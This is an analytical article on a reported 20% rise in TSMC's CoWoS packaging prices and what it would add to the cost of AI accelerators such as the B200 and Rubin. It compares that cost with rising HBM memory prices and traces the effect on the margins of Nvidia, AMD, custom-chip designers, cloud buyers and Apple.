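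Amkor offers both silicon interposers and packages with polymer wiring. It is only partly a rival to TSMC, since it works under licence for TSMC and agreed in 2025 to assemble EMIB packages for Intel. Its Arizona campus should attract customers who want the whole chip made in America. Until production starts there in 2028, Amkor can relieve the shortage a little without putting much pressure on TSMC's prices.

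Samsung's I-Cube packaging uses either a silicon interposer (I-CubeS) or bridges (I-CubeE). Samsung showed a version with four HBM stacks in 2021 and has since developed one with eight. Its known customers include Baidu, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks and the South Korean chip designer Rebellions. Samsung can also make the processor and the HBM, which should appeal to a buyer who can't find enough memory. But TSMC makes the dies for most large AI chip designers. To use Samsung's packaging, they would have to ship those dies to a competing foundry or redesign them for Samsung's factories.

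Powertech, a Taiwanese OSAT, packages chips on rectangular panels of 510 by 515 mm. One panel has nearly four times the area of a wafer and could hold 49 square packages of 5.5 reticles, compared with about nine on a wafer. Powertech has used panels for simpler chips for several years. In 2025 it aimed to reach volume production of AI packages in 2027, but it did not name the customers. Fine wiring is harder to print accurately over a larger area, and a bad panel wastes far more material than a bad wafer. Powertech could become a cheap supplier, but it has not yet shown that it can package the largest accelerators.

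In a September 2026 forecast carried by I-Connect007, TrendForce expected CoWoS-L to remain the main package for AI chips through 2028. That seems reasonable because new packages take a long time to approve. But EMIB could still win a few large designs, and that might be enough to weaken TSMC's position in later negotiations.

### Why TSMC might hold back

Packaging helps TSMC sell wafers, so charging more for it could reduce wafer sales. If packaging is 12% of revenue, a 10% price rise would bring in about $2 billion a year. Losing about 2% of its other sales would reduce TSMC's gross profit by the same amount. That loss is unlikely during a shortage, when another customer would buy the wafers. It becomes more likely around 2028, when new plants open and customers are choosing suppliers for later chips.

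TSMC also needs customers to share their product plans years in advance. Wei said in July that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to volume production, and he named customer trust as one of the three foundations of the business. A customer who felt exploited could share less, or pay to develop a competitor's process. A 20% rise alone seems unlikely to destroy that trust, but repeated increases, along with surcharges and demands for early payment, might do so.

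Wei's talk of partnership is partly self-interested, which makes it more believable. TSMC can charge more and still want to stay well below the highest price its customers would pay this year.

### Larger packages and CoPoS

TSMC's plans should strengthen its hold on the largest designs. 凤凰网 expects the 14-reticle version planned for 2029 to cover about 12,000 square millimetres and carry at least 16 HBM stacks. The whole system could use 2–3 kilowatts. At that size and heat, ordinary substrates bend too much, so TSMC may need glass ones. Each package would also use a large part of a wafer, which adds to the case for CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), TSMC's planned panel version of CoWoS.

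CoPoS also involves glass, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TSMC to use the glass only temporarily during manufacturing at first, according to ProPakistani's *TSMC's new tech could improve performance and cut AI chip costs* (2026). Some coverage confuses CoPoS with glass-core substrates, a separate development in which the glass would stay in the finished package.

Mujtaba says in *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Packaging to Replace CoWoS* that CoPoS would cut costs by 30% and that packages would fill over 90% of the available area. The saving is plausible in principle. Nine square packages, each with an area of 5.5 reticles, cover 60% of a wafer, while 16 cover 79% of a 310 mm square panel. If wafers and panels cost the same to process per square millimetre, each package would cost 24% less on the panel, or 33% less if packages filled 90% of it. But early panels will probably cost more per square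 millimetre, and attaching each die will take just as long.

The number of packages that fit on a panel also depends on their shape. A 310 mm panel holds only four square packages of 14 reticles each, which leaves half of it empty. It would hold six if each measured 100 by 120 mm, compared with two or three on a wafer.

Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, expects panel packaging to offer less dense connections than CoWoS at first, according to *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026). The most demanding accelerators may therefore stay on wafers even after CoPoS is ready.

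The first equipment for a CoPoS pilot line arrived in February 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026). TechNews' *供應鏈已提供產品與耗材，台積電 CoPoS 先進封裝進入核心測試階段* (2026) reported that TSMC had begun testing the line and its machines by June. In July Wei said that the cheaper alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature. A Korean report said panel production would begin in 2027, but people in Taiwan's industry doubted it, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026). TrendForce puts production in 2028, at a plant in Chiayi, which would give customers more time to approve the process.

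CoPoS could eventually help distinguish between the two explanations. TSMC should pass some of the saving from CoPoS on to customers if it sets packaging prices mainly by cost, but it could keep the saving as extra margin if it still has more orders than it can fill in 2028.

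## How much would the rise add to the cost of one AI accelerator?

A 20% rise in the price of CoWoS would add roughly $220, or about 3%, to the cost of making an Nvidia B200. It would probably add about $300 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. Both amounts are well under 1% of what Nvidia charges for each chip. Higher memory prices in 2027 will probably add at least five times as much to the cost of either chip.

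### From the packaging price to the chip price

Let s be packaging's share of the chip's production cost, and r the rise in the packaging price. If nothing else changes:

increase in production cost = s × r

If production cost is a fraction c of the selling price, and the seller adds exactly its extra cost to that price:

increase in selling price = c × s × r

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If packaging makes up 15% of the production cost, it costs $1,500. A 20% rise in the packaging price would add $300, which is 3% of the production cost and 0.75% of the selling price.

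Only work whose price rises counts toward s, so final assembly by an OSAT does not count unless the OSAT also raises its price.

### What a B200 costs to make

Nvidia doesn't publish its production costs. The most detailed public estimate for a Blackwell chip is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
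| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts, module assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

If packaging makes up 17% of the production cost, a 10% rise in the packaging price adds $110, or 1.7% of that cost. A 20% rise adds $220, or 3.4%. Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000–40,000, so $220 is 0.55–0.73% of the selling price.

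Epoch AI estimated the packaging cost per chip by taking TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, working out how much of it came from Nvidia's CoWoS orders, and dividing that by 4.5–5 million Blackwell chips. Wafer prices can be used to check this estimate. Epoch AI puts a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000. About 16 B200 packages should fit on a CoWoS-L wafer, so if 95% of them work, each good one costs about $1,120. The two methods agree closely, but they aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI also estimated the wafer price.

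The $1,000 for faulty packages is the value of the good dies and memory that Nvidia loses when a package fails. It would stay the same if TSMC charged more for CoWoS, so s excludes it. Including it would nearly double s, to 33%.

The $1,000 loss is also one of the least certain figures in the estimate, with a range of $420–1,700. It implies that about 79% of packages work, which may have been true early in Blackwell's production but is far below the 98% that TSMC now reports for several AI products. At 95%, the loss would be $200 and the whole chip would cost about $5,600. Nvidia would then save $800 a chip, nearly four times what a 20% CoWoS rise would add.

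The estimate has no separate line for testing. Tests on the finished module are included in the last $500, and TSMC's own tests are probably included in the packaging price. Even if that entire $500 also rose by 20%, the total increase would be $320, or 5%.

A 2024 estimate supports the total. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James put the cost of making a B200 at about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware. If $1,100 of that went on packaging, packaging's share of the cost (s) would be 18%.

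### Rises of 10% and 20%

Epoch AI also estimated component costs across all AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging's share of the total fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% in the last quarter of 2025 because spending on memory grew faster. The low and high cases below use the ends of the likely range for late 2025, 11–19%. The selling-price columns assume that c is 20%, in line with the estimate that Nvidia keeps about 80% of a B200's price after production costs.

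| Packaging's share (s) | 10% rise: production cost | 10% rise: selling price | 20% rise: production cost | 20% rise: selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 11% | +1.1% | +0.22% | +2.2% | +0.44% |
| Middle, 15% | +1.5% | +0.30% | +3.0% | +0.60% |
| High, 19% | +1.9% | +0.38% | +3.8% | +0.76% |

The size of the price rise, r, matters most. Raising r from 10% to 20% doubles the added cost, while raising s from its low to its high value increases the added cost by about 70%. Epoch AI's widest range for s, 9–22%, would matter slightly more than r, but reaching either end of it requires packaging to be at one extreme of its likely cost and every other component at the opposite extreme.

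The increase in selling price also depends on c. In the middle case with a 20% packaging price rise, a chip sold for only twice its production cost would need a 1.5% price increase instead of 0.6%.

A buyer who wants the answer in dollars doesn't need s at all:

extra cost per chip = r × wafer price ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Package size matters because fewer large packages fit on a wafer. A wafer holds only about nine square packages of 5.5 reticles. At the same wafer price and a 95% yield, each would cost about $2,000, so a 20% rise would add about $400. AMD's MI455X, which has 12 HBM stacks, may be about this size. The increase could be larger, because TSMC may charge more per wafer for its most difficult packages.

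### An estimate for Rubin

There doesn't seem to be a free public cost breakdown for Rubin that lists packaging separately. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, sells a line-by-line model of the whole Rubin rack, *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, for $10,000. But we can make a rough estimate from the figures for Blackwell and some assumptions.

If Rubin's interposer covers about five reticles, 12 fit on a wafer. At $17,000 a wafer and a 95% yield, packaging costs about $1,500 per good chip. This is close to the $1,375–1,540 implied by Epoch AI's assumption that packaging a B300 costs 25–40% more than packaging a B200. Rubin's main dies should cost about $1,100 if they have the same area and yield as the B200's but come from 3nm wafers at $20,000 each. Other parts might cost $800, the top of the range Epoch AI uses for AI chips.

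Memory is the hard part, because estimates of the price of HBM4 differ by a factor of three.

| HBM4 price per gigabyte | Where the price comes from | Memory per chip | Production cost | Packaging's share | Effect of a 20% CoWoS rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16.60 | Older estimates, according to Bernstein | $4,800 | $8,500 | 18% | +3.5% |
| $32 | Cantor's report on SK hynix's price for Nvidia | $9,200 | $13,200 | 11% | +2.3% |
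| $53 | Bernstein's forecast for 2027 | $15,300 | $19,500 | 8% | +1.5% |

These production costs include an allowance for dies and memory lost in the 5% of packages that fail. The CoWoS rise adds $300 in every row, and the percentage increase shrinks only because the memory gets more expensive. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. The extra $300 would be 0.55% of that price.

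Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* allows a partial check. It puts the cost of a "Superchip", a module with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, at $38,902, including $24,297 for memory. The memory figure seems to include the HBM for only one GPU, at $4,943. If the module's total includes the HBM for both, about $9,700 is left for everything except memory. Under the assumptions above, two Rubins would account for roughly $7,400 of that, leaving $2,300 for the CPU and the board. That remainder is plausible, but this check alone can't confirm the packaging cost.

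### Memory prices matter much more

Memory makers sell HBM mainly through annual contracts, so its price can lag well behind the rest of the memory market. Nvidia began negotiating 2026 contracts in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and initial 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, were lower than in 2025. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) describes how a shortage of ordinary memory then pushed prices back up. By June 2026, TrendForce was forecasting in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that contract prices would multiply in 2027.

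The industry quotes HBM prices per gigabit, or one-eighth of a gigabyte. TrendForce expects the average price to rise 121%, from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. Part of that increase comes from customers moving to the more expensive HBM4, so the 121% figure overstates the increase for any single chip.

The B200 uses HBM3E memory. *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* (董) puts the price of HBM3E at about $1.50 per gigabit in October 2026, and TrendForce forecasts $2.30–2.50 for 2027. At 192 gigabytes per chip, that increase would add $1,230–1,540 to the cost of a B200, roughly six or seven times as much as a 20% CoWoS rise.

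HBM4 prices are harder to establish. In August the investment bank Cantor reported, from conversations at an industry event, that SK hynix had set its price at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD (박 (2026), in *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). 권 puts Samsung's price at around $4 to the high $4s per gigabit, or about $32–39 per gigabyte, but reports that some of SK hynix's supply was priced only in the low $3s per gigabit, or about $24–26 per gigabyte. Bernstein's $53 is well above all of these and is probably too high.

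If memory cost $24 per gigabyte instead of the $16.60 in older estimates, a Rubin would cost about $2,100 more to make. At $32, it would cost $4,400 more. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $288 to Nvidia's cost per Rubin, about as much as a 20% increase in the price of CoWoS.

The memory increases are also more certain. On 28 October, the day after the CoWoS report, SK hynix's finance chief said the company had agreed 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, and that the terms fully reflected HBM4's higher value. The remarks, reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026), didn't include the prices.

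Each of TSMC's reported wafer price increases would add less to the cost of a B200 than a 10% CoWoS rise. The average increase of 3–4% reported for January 2026 would have added about $30, and the basic increase of 5–10% that Nikkei reported for 2027 would add another $45–90.

Higher wafer prices could add more to Rubin's cost than the CoWoS rise. The *Commercial Times* has also reported a possible rise of up to 15% for 3nm wafers in the second half of 2026. If TSMC raised wafer prices by 15% and then by another 10% in 2027, Rubin's dies would cost about $290 more. A 20% CoWoS rise, the top of the reported range, would add almost the same amount. TSMC hasn't confirmed either increase.

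### From one chip to a whole rack

Nvidia sells many of its accelerators in complete racks. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, plus networking, cooling and power equipment. Morgan Stanley estimates the price at $7,803,148, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. This is what a cloud company would pay, not what the rack costs Nvidia to make.

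A 20% rise would add $300 per GPU, or $21,600 for all 72. The Vera CPUs also use CoWoS, but they are much smaller. If about 57 fit on a wafer and packaging each wafer costs $12,000, the price of CoWoS-S, the rise would add about $42 per CPU, or $1,500 for all 36. Any switch chips that use CoWoS would add a little more. The total is about $23,000, or 0.3% of the rack's price. A 10% rise would add half as much.

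The previous generation's rack, with 72 B300s, costs about $4 million. A 20% rise in CoWoS prices would add $20,000–22,000, or about 0.5%. The percentage is higher than for the newer rack because the older rack costs less, while its packaging costs about the same.

A Rubin rack holds 20,736 gigabytes of HBM4. Raising the memory price from $16.60 to $32 per gigabyte adds about $320,000, or 14 times as much as the CoWoS rise. At Bernstein's $53, the increase would be $755,000. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the bank's figure for the whole rack is $1.3 million above Morgan Stanley's. That gap is larger than $755,000, so Bernstein must also be assuming higher prices for other memory, a markup by Nvidia, or both.

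The ordinary memory attached to the CPUs is expensive too. Nvidia may halve the amount to save money and ease the shortage, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). GF Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that this would cut the cost of that memory from about $1.2 million a rack to $586,000. The saving would be more than 25 times what a 20% CoWoS price rise would add.

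Estimates for later racks may already be out of date for the same reason. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* puts the rack's 82,944 gigabytes of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, at $1.53 million, or about $18.50 per gigabyte. TrendForce expects HBM4E to cost more than $40 per gigabyte in 2027, which would bring the rack's memory to over $3.3 million. Even if a 20% CoWoS rise added $400 to the cost of each of the rack's 144 GPUs, the total increase would be less than $60,000.

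## What would the rise mean for Nvidia, AMD and other AI chip buyers?

If TSMC charged 20% more for CoWoS and Nvidia absorbed the whole increase, Nvidia's gross margin would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. AMD and the designers of custom AI chips have lower gross margins, so they might lose 1 to 1.5 points on their AI chips. For most of these companies, a packaging shortage would cost far more than a 20% price rise. The rise would barely affect cloud customers.

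### Nvidia

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so its direct costs were 25.2% of revenue. If Nvidia absorbed the whole price rise, its gross margin would fall by 25.2% multiplied by packaging's share of production cost and by the size of the rise. The table uses a packaging share of 11–19%, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

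| Seller | Gross margin | Loss from a 10% rise | Loss from a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, latest quarter | 74.8% | 0.3–0.5 points | 0.6–1.0 points |
| Custom chip designer (assumed margin) | 60% | 0.4–0.8 points | 0.9–1.5 points |
| AMD, low end of its target | 55% | 0.5–0.9 points | 1.0–1.7 points |

Nvidia's true figure is probably near the bottom of its range, because it also sells racks, cables and network equipment that contain little or no CoWoS. Its total CoWoS spending gives a better estimate. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use 780,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, which would cost about $13 billion at $17,000 each. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, will be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the last quarter. A 20% price rise would have cost it about $2.7 billion that year, or 0.6 points of margin, and a 10% rise half as much. The effect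 on margin is almost the same for the following year, because revenue should grow only slightly faster than Nvidia's use of wafers.

The effect on Nvidia's margin would be smaller than the company's forecasting error. In August, Nvidia forecast a third-quarter margin of 74%, plus or minus half a point, and the actual margin was 0.8 points above 74%.

Memory prices have hurt Nvidia's margin much more. On the August earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said that memory prices had risen more than expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that the margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% by the January quarter, then settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028 (FactSet (2026), *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*). Jensen Huang, chief executive until he resigned in November, said Nvidia had decided to "rip the band-aid off" after absorbing cost increases (Moriarty (2026), *Nvidia CEO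 Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). Neither mentioned packaging on the call.

Three weeks after the CoWoS report, Nvidia's gross margin forecast for the January quarter was still 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is weak evidence against a rise, because the forecast range is wider than the effect of a 20% increase. A price change in January would also take time to affect margins. In July, Nvidia held inventory equal to about four months' cost of sales, so many of the chips it sells early in 2027 will have been packaged at the old price.

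### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the July increase mainly to memory. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. Kress said in November that the supply agreements now run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

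Packaging would make up only about 5% of the $390 billion total. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to need 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, and these would cost about $20 billion.

The commitments would protect Nvidia from a price rise only if they fix the price as well as the quantity. Nvidia doesn't disclose the terms or list the amounts by supplier. It has also mentioned prepayments for supply and capacity in its annual reports, but these can secure supply and may still not fix the price.

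### AMD

AMD has more to lose from each percentage point of extra cost. In November 2025 it told investors to expect a gross margin of 55–58% over the next three to five years, and its executives have said that AI accelerators have lower margins than the company average. But AMD also sells many PC and console chips that don't use CoWoS, so its company-wide loss would be smaller than in the table.

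AMD may need 530,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, four times as many as in 2026. At $12,000–17,000 a wafer, a 20% price increase would add $1.3–1.8 billion to its bill. The added cost would be lower if AMD sent much of the packaging for its Venice server CPU to outside packaging companies (OSATs) and they didn't raise their own prices.

AMD's bigger disadvantage is again memory. If Cantor's figures are right, AMD pays SK hynix $8 more per gigabyte of HBM4 than Nvidia does, which comes to about $3,500 on an MI455X. A 20% CoWoS rise would add about $400.

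AMD has less freedom than Nvidia to raise prices because it has to persuade customers to leave Nvidia's software. But Nvidia's price increases should let AMD raise its prices somewhat.

### Will chip companies pass the increase on?

24/7 Wall St. called the reported rise a "margin event" that would either raise prices for cloud companies or reduce chipmakers' margins, but it could easily do both.

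Suppose a Rubin chip sells for $55,000 and costs $13,200 to make, a margin of 76%. If a 20% CoWoS rise adds $300 to the cost and Nvidia absorbs it, the margin falls by 0.55 percentage points. If Nvidia raises the price by $300, its profit per chip stays the same, but the margin still falls by 0.41 points because the price is higher. To keep the margin at 76%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $1,250, to $56,250.

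How soon a seller can pass on higher costs depends on its contracts. In August, Amazon's cloud business agreed to deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028. If these were all Rubins sold at fixed prices, a 20% CoWoS rise would cost Nvidia up to $600 million over two years. In October 2025, AMD signed a similar long-term agreement with OpenAI for six gigawatts of accelerators. The public doesn't know whether either contract lets the seller raise prices to cover higher costs.

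Nvidia has already shown that it can charge more. Kress described its price increases for early 2027 as "executed", and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Kress spoke two months before the CoWoS report, so the increases she described can't be a response to it. They don't fully restore Nvidia's margin, which suggests that the company is sharing the cost of memory with its customers.

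Nvidia, AMD and other AI chip designers could pass on the increase with less risk of losing orders than if only one of them had to pay it, because most of their rivals also buy packaging from TSMC and would face the same rise. The main exceptions would be designers that move to Intel's EMIB packaging and those that already have a fixed price from TSMC.

Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it could probably charge more even if TSMC's prices stayed the same. If Nvidia does raise prices in 2027, the higher packaging price won't necessarily be the cause.

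### Capacity is worth more than the discount

Alternatively, the price rise may matter little to Nvidia and AMD. In August, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but it had enough supply for growth of only about 70%. In November, it raised the supply-limited figure to about 75%. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year.

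Nvidia would make less gross profit on B200s from 99 wafers at the old price than from 100 at a price 20% higher. A wafer yields about 15 good B200s, which cost an estimated $6,400 each to make and sell for $30,000–40,000, so each wafer brings Nvidia $354,000–504,000 in gross profit. A 20% price rise on 100 wafers would cost it $340,000.

This calculation only works if packaging is the production bottleneck. If Nvidia has run out of HBM, an extra CoWoS wafer is worth nothing to it. In August, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the worst shortages, including memory, foundry capacity and power for data centres. Huang declined and said "our entire supply chain is challenged", according to FactSet's transcript.

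Paying more also doesn't create capacity by itself. In 2024 Nvidia reportedly agreed to a higher packaging price to get ahead of competitors, but a rise that applies to everyone doesn't move any customer up the queue. Customers gain only if TSMC uses the money to expand faster, which it may not do because it isn't short of money now.

Nvidia will probably accept the price rise to protect its access to CoWoS capacity, since it would be foolish to risk that access over half a percentage point of margin. The rise would still reduce its margins, as some investors expect, at least until Nvidia sets new prices.

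### Google, Amazon and the custom chip designers

Companies that use custom AI chips often don't buy the packaging themselves. Broadcom usually buys the wafers, packaging and other parts for Google's TPU and sells Google the finished product, so Broadcom would be the first to pay a higher CoWoS price. In other arrangements, the cloud company pays TSMC directly and hires a designer only for the engineering. Google would pay the increase first if it bought TPUs that way.

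Broadcom's company-wide gross margin, in the upper 70s percent in late 2025, is a poor guide to its exposure because much of its revenue comes from software, and its custom chips have lower margins. In December 2025, Broadcom warned that a larger share of AI sales would cut its gross margin by about one percentage point in one quarter. A 20% CoWoS price rise might reduce the margin on its AI chips by roughly the same amount. Marvell, which has worked with Amazon on its Trainium chips, had a gross margin of around 60% at the time. It has less software income to soften the effect and depends on fewer large AI customers.

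These designers may find it harder than Nvidia to pass costs on. Each sells a given chip to one buyer, which knows roughly what the parts cost and can hire another designer for the next generation. Google has already brought in MediaTek alongside Broadcom. But a cloud company can't easily replace a chip that is about to enter production, so designers have more bargaining power over current chips than over those due in 2028 or 2029.

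The same dollar increase would raise the price of a lower-margin chip by a larger percentage. If packaging makes up 15% of production cost, a 20% packaging price rise passed on dollar for dollar would raise the chip's price by 1.2% at a 60% designer margin and by 0.6% at an 80% margin. A cloud company that pays TSMC and the memory makers directly would bear the full 3% increase in production cost, but its chips should still be cheaper because it avoids the designer's markup on those parts.

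The increase would also reduce profit gradually at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, because they treat AI chips as equipment and spread the cost over about five or six years. An extra $200 on a Google TPU would add $30–40 a year to expenses. Amazon is exposed through both its own Trainium chips and its Nvidia order. Microsoft makes relatively few of its own chips, so it would pay mostly through Nvidia's prices.

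The largest cloud companies' budgets are big enough to absorb the price rise. Kress said in August that the top five would spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects customers to want 2.69 million CoWoS wafers in 2027. If TSMC supplied them all at a base price of $17,000 each, a 20% rise would add about $9 billion. Even if the five companies bore that whole increase, it would equal 0.7% of their planned spending that year.

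### Smaller chip companies

A small company is likely to lose access to CoWoS before the price rise cuts much into its margin. A start-up might order 1,000 CoWoS wafers, get 15 good chips from each and sell them for $10,000 apiece, making $150 million in sales. A 20% price rise would add $3.4 million to its costs, or about 2% of sales. If TSMC supplied only 700 wafers, the start-up would lose $45 million in sales. It may lose more if its chips are delayed, because a chip that arrives a year late competes with Nvidia's next generation.

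Small companies also can't promise suppliers billions of dollars of orders through 2029, and TSMC's reported credit limits would make some of them pay cash in advance. The same start-up would need $17 million for packaging alone before selling anything, and probably much more for memory.

There is only indirect evidence that smaller buyers are already being squeezed out. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Nvidia and AMD will together account for about 65% of CoWoS demand in both 2026 and 2027, which leaves everyone else's combined share unchanged. TSMC also has a reason to keep smaller customers, since it would have less bargaining power if Nvidia were nearly its only buyer. Stocks of CoWoS-S built up during 2025, which suggests that a company with a modest design could get capacity even when the version Nvidia uses was fully booked.

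Some start-ups have designed chips that don't need CoWoS. Cerebras, for example, makes a single processor from an entire wafer and keeps its working memory on the same silicon, so it doesn't need HBM either. One drawback is that each processor has much less memory than a rack of GPUs.

Smaller cloud companies, which buy finished accelerators, face a similar problem with credit. Kress said AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data centre leases for some of its cloud partners, and far more for a site that OpenAI will use. Another $300 per chip is a minor concern for a company that needs such a guarantee to lease a data centre.

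### The price of computing

A 20% CoWoS price rise would add $23,000 to the cost of making a Vera Rubin rack. The rack's price would go up by 0.3% if Nvidia passed on only that amount, or by about 1.2% if it raised the price enough to keep its percentage margin.

Cloud companies pay for more than racks. Huang said in August that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion goes to Nvidia. The rise would add between 0.2% and 0.8% to the whole investment, and a smaller percentage once electricity and staff are included. A GPU that rents for $4 an hour would cost 1 to 3 cents more per hour.

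The cloud company might not raise its rental price. Kress said every cloud was fully using its Nvidia chips, so rental prices probably depend more on how many GPUs are available than on what each one cost. In that case, a packaging delay would raise rental prices more than a 20% increase in packaging costs would.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a cost increase of 0.2–0.8% would offset between seven hours and a little over a day of the decline.

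That comparison suits a customer who wants a fixed level of ability, such as a company sorting invoices with a model that is already good enough. Much of the 13-fold fall comes from smaller models and better software, which don't help a lab that has to rent 100,000 GPUs to train its next model. The lab would pay the extra 1 to 3 cents an hour per GPU, or about $9–26 million a year on a bill of $3.5 billion.

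## Would Apple and the makers of phones and PCs pay more?

The CoWoS price rise probably wouldn't make Apple or other phone and PC makers pay more. Phones, gaming graphics cards and nearly all PCs don't contain CoWoS, so the rise wouldn't directly increase the cost of making them. Device prices are rising fast, mainly because AI data centres are taking so much of the world's memory. High-end Macs are the most exposed consumer products, but if TSMC also raised the price of a related process by 20%, that might add only about $20 per Mac.

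Most devices don't need CoWoS because their processors need far fewer connections to memory. A PC memory module has only 64 data wires, few enough for a circuit board to carry, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*.

### Apple's iPhone and Mac chips

Apple buys several kinds of packaging from TSMC. From 2016 its iPhone processors used InFO (Integrated Fan-Out). According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro*, the iPhone 18 Pro uses the A20 Pro, Apple's first 2nm phone chip. The A20 Pro apparently uses WMCM (Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module) instead of InFO. DIGITIMES's *A20 Pro封裝大改版 iPhone 18 Pro傳強化AI與散熱* (2026) reported the change in June, based on a leaked circuit board design.

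| Chip | Packaging | How it differs from CoWoS |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone processors before the A20 Pro | InFO | TSMC moulds the processor into a thin slab and builds wiring directly on it; the memory sits on top |
| A20 Pro | WMCM | Processor and ordinary phone memory sit side by side on a thin wiring layer, without an interposer or separate substrate |
| M5, and probably M6 | Single processor die on a substrate | There are no processor dies to connect |
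| M5 Pro and M5 Max | SoIC (System on Integrated Chips) | Copper pads bond directly to each other, without microbumps |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 50, AMD Radeon RX 9000 | Single die on a substrate | Memory chips sit on the circuit board |
| AMD Ryzen desktop processors | Several dies on a substrate | The substrate carries the wiring between dies |
| Intel Core Ultra | Foveros | Intel joins the dies on a silicon base in its own plants |

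WMCM and CoWoS overlap a little. *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* (2026) calls WMCM an extension of the CoWoS family, and both processes can place memory beside a processor before the wafer is cut. But none of the accounts of the October report mentions WMCM. If WMCM cost $10 a phone and TSMC raised that price by 20% too, Apple would pay $2 more per phone.

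The M5 Pro and M5 Max are closer to CoWoS. Apple (2026) says only that "advanced packaging" joins their two dies. An early article suggested that the dies were stacked vertically, but Apple corrected this and said the parts sit side by side (Sohail, *M5 Pro & M5 Max Feature Vertically Stacked Dies*). TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis* found a silicon interposer and SoIC-X, the version of SoIC that bonds copper directly to copper. Counterpoint Research thinks the process is probably a different version, SoIC-mH. TechInsights' account is stronger because it took the package apart, but both describe a form of SoIC.

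TSMC might raise the price of packaging Apple's M5 Pro along with that of CoWoS, because the chip has a silicon interposer. If the interposer covers half a reticle, about 125 would fit on a wafer. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer, packaging would cost roughly $96 a chip. A 20% rise would add $19, or 1% of the price of a $2,000 laptop. The cheaper MacBook Air would not be affected, because it uses the standard M5, which is a conventional single die according to Macsales' *Inside the M5 Pro and M5 Max*.

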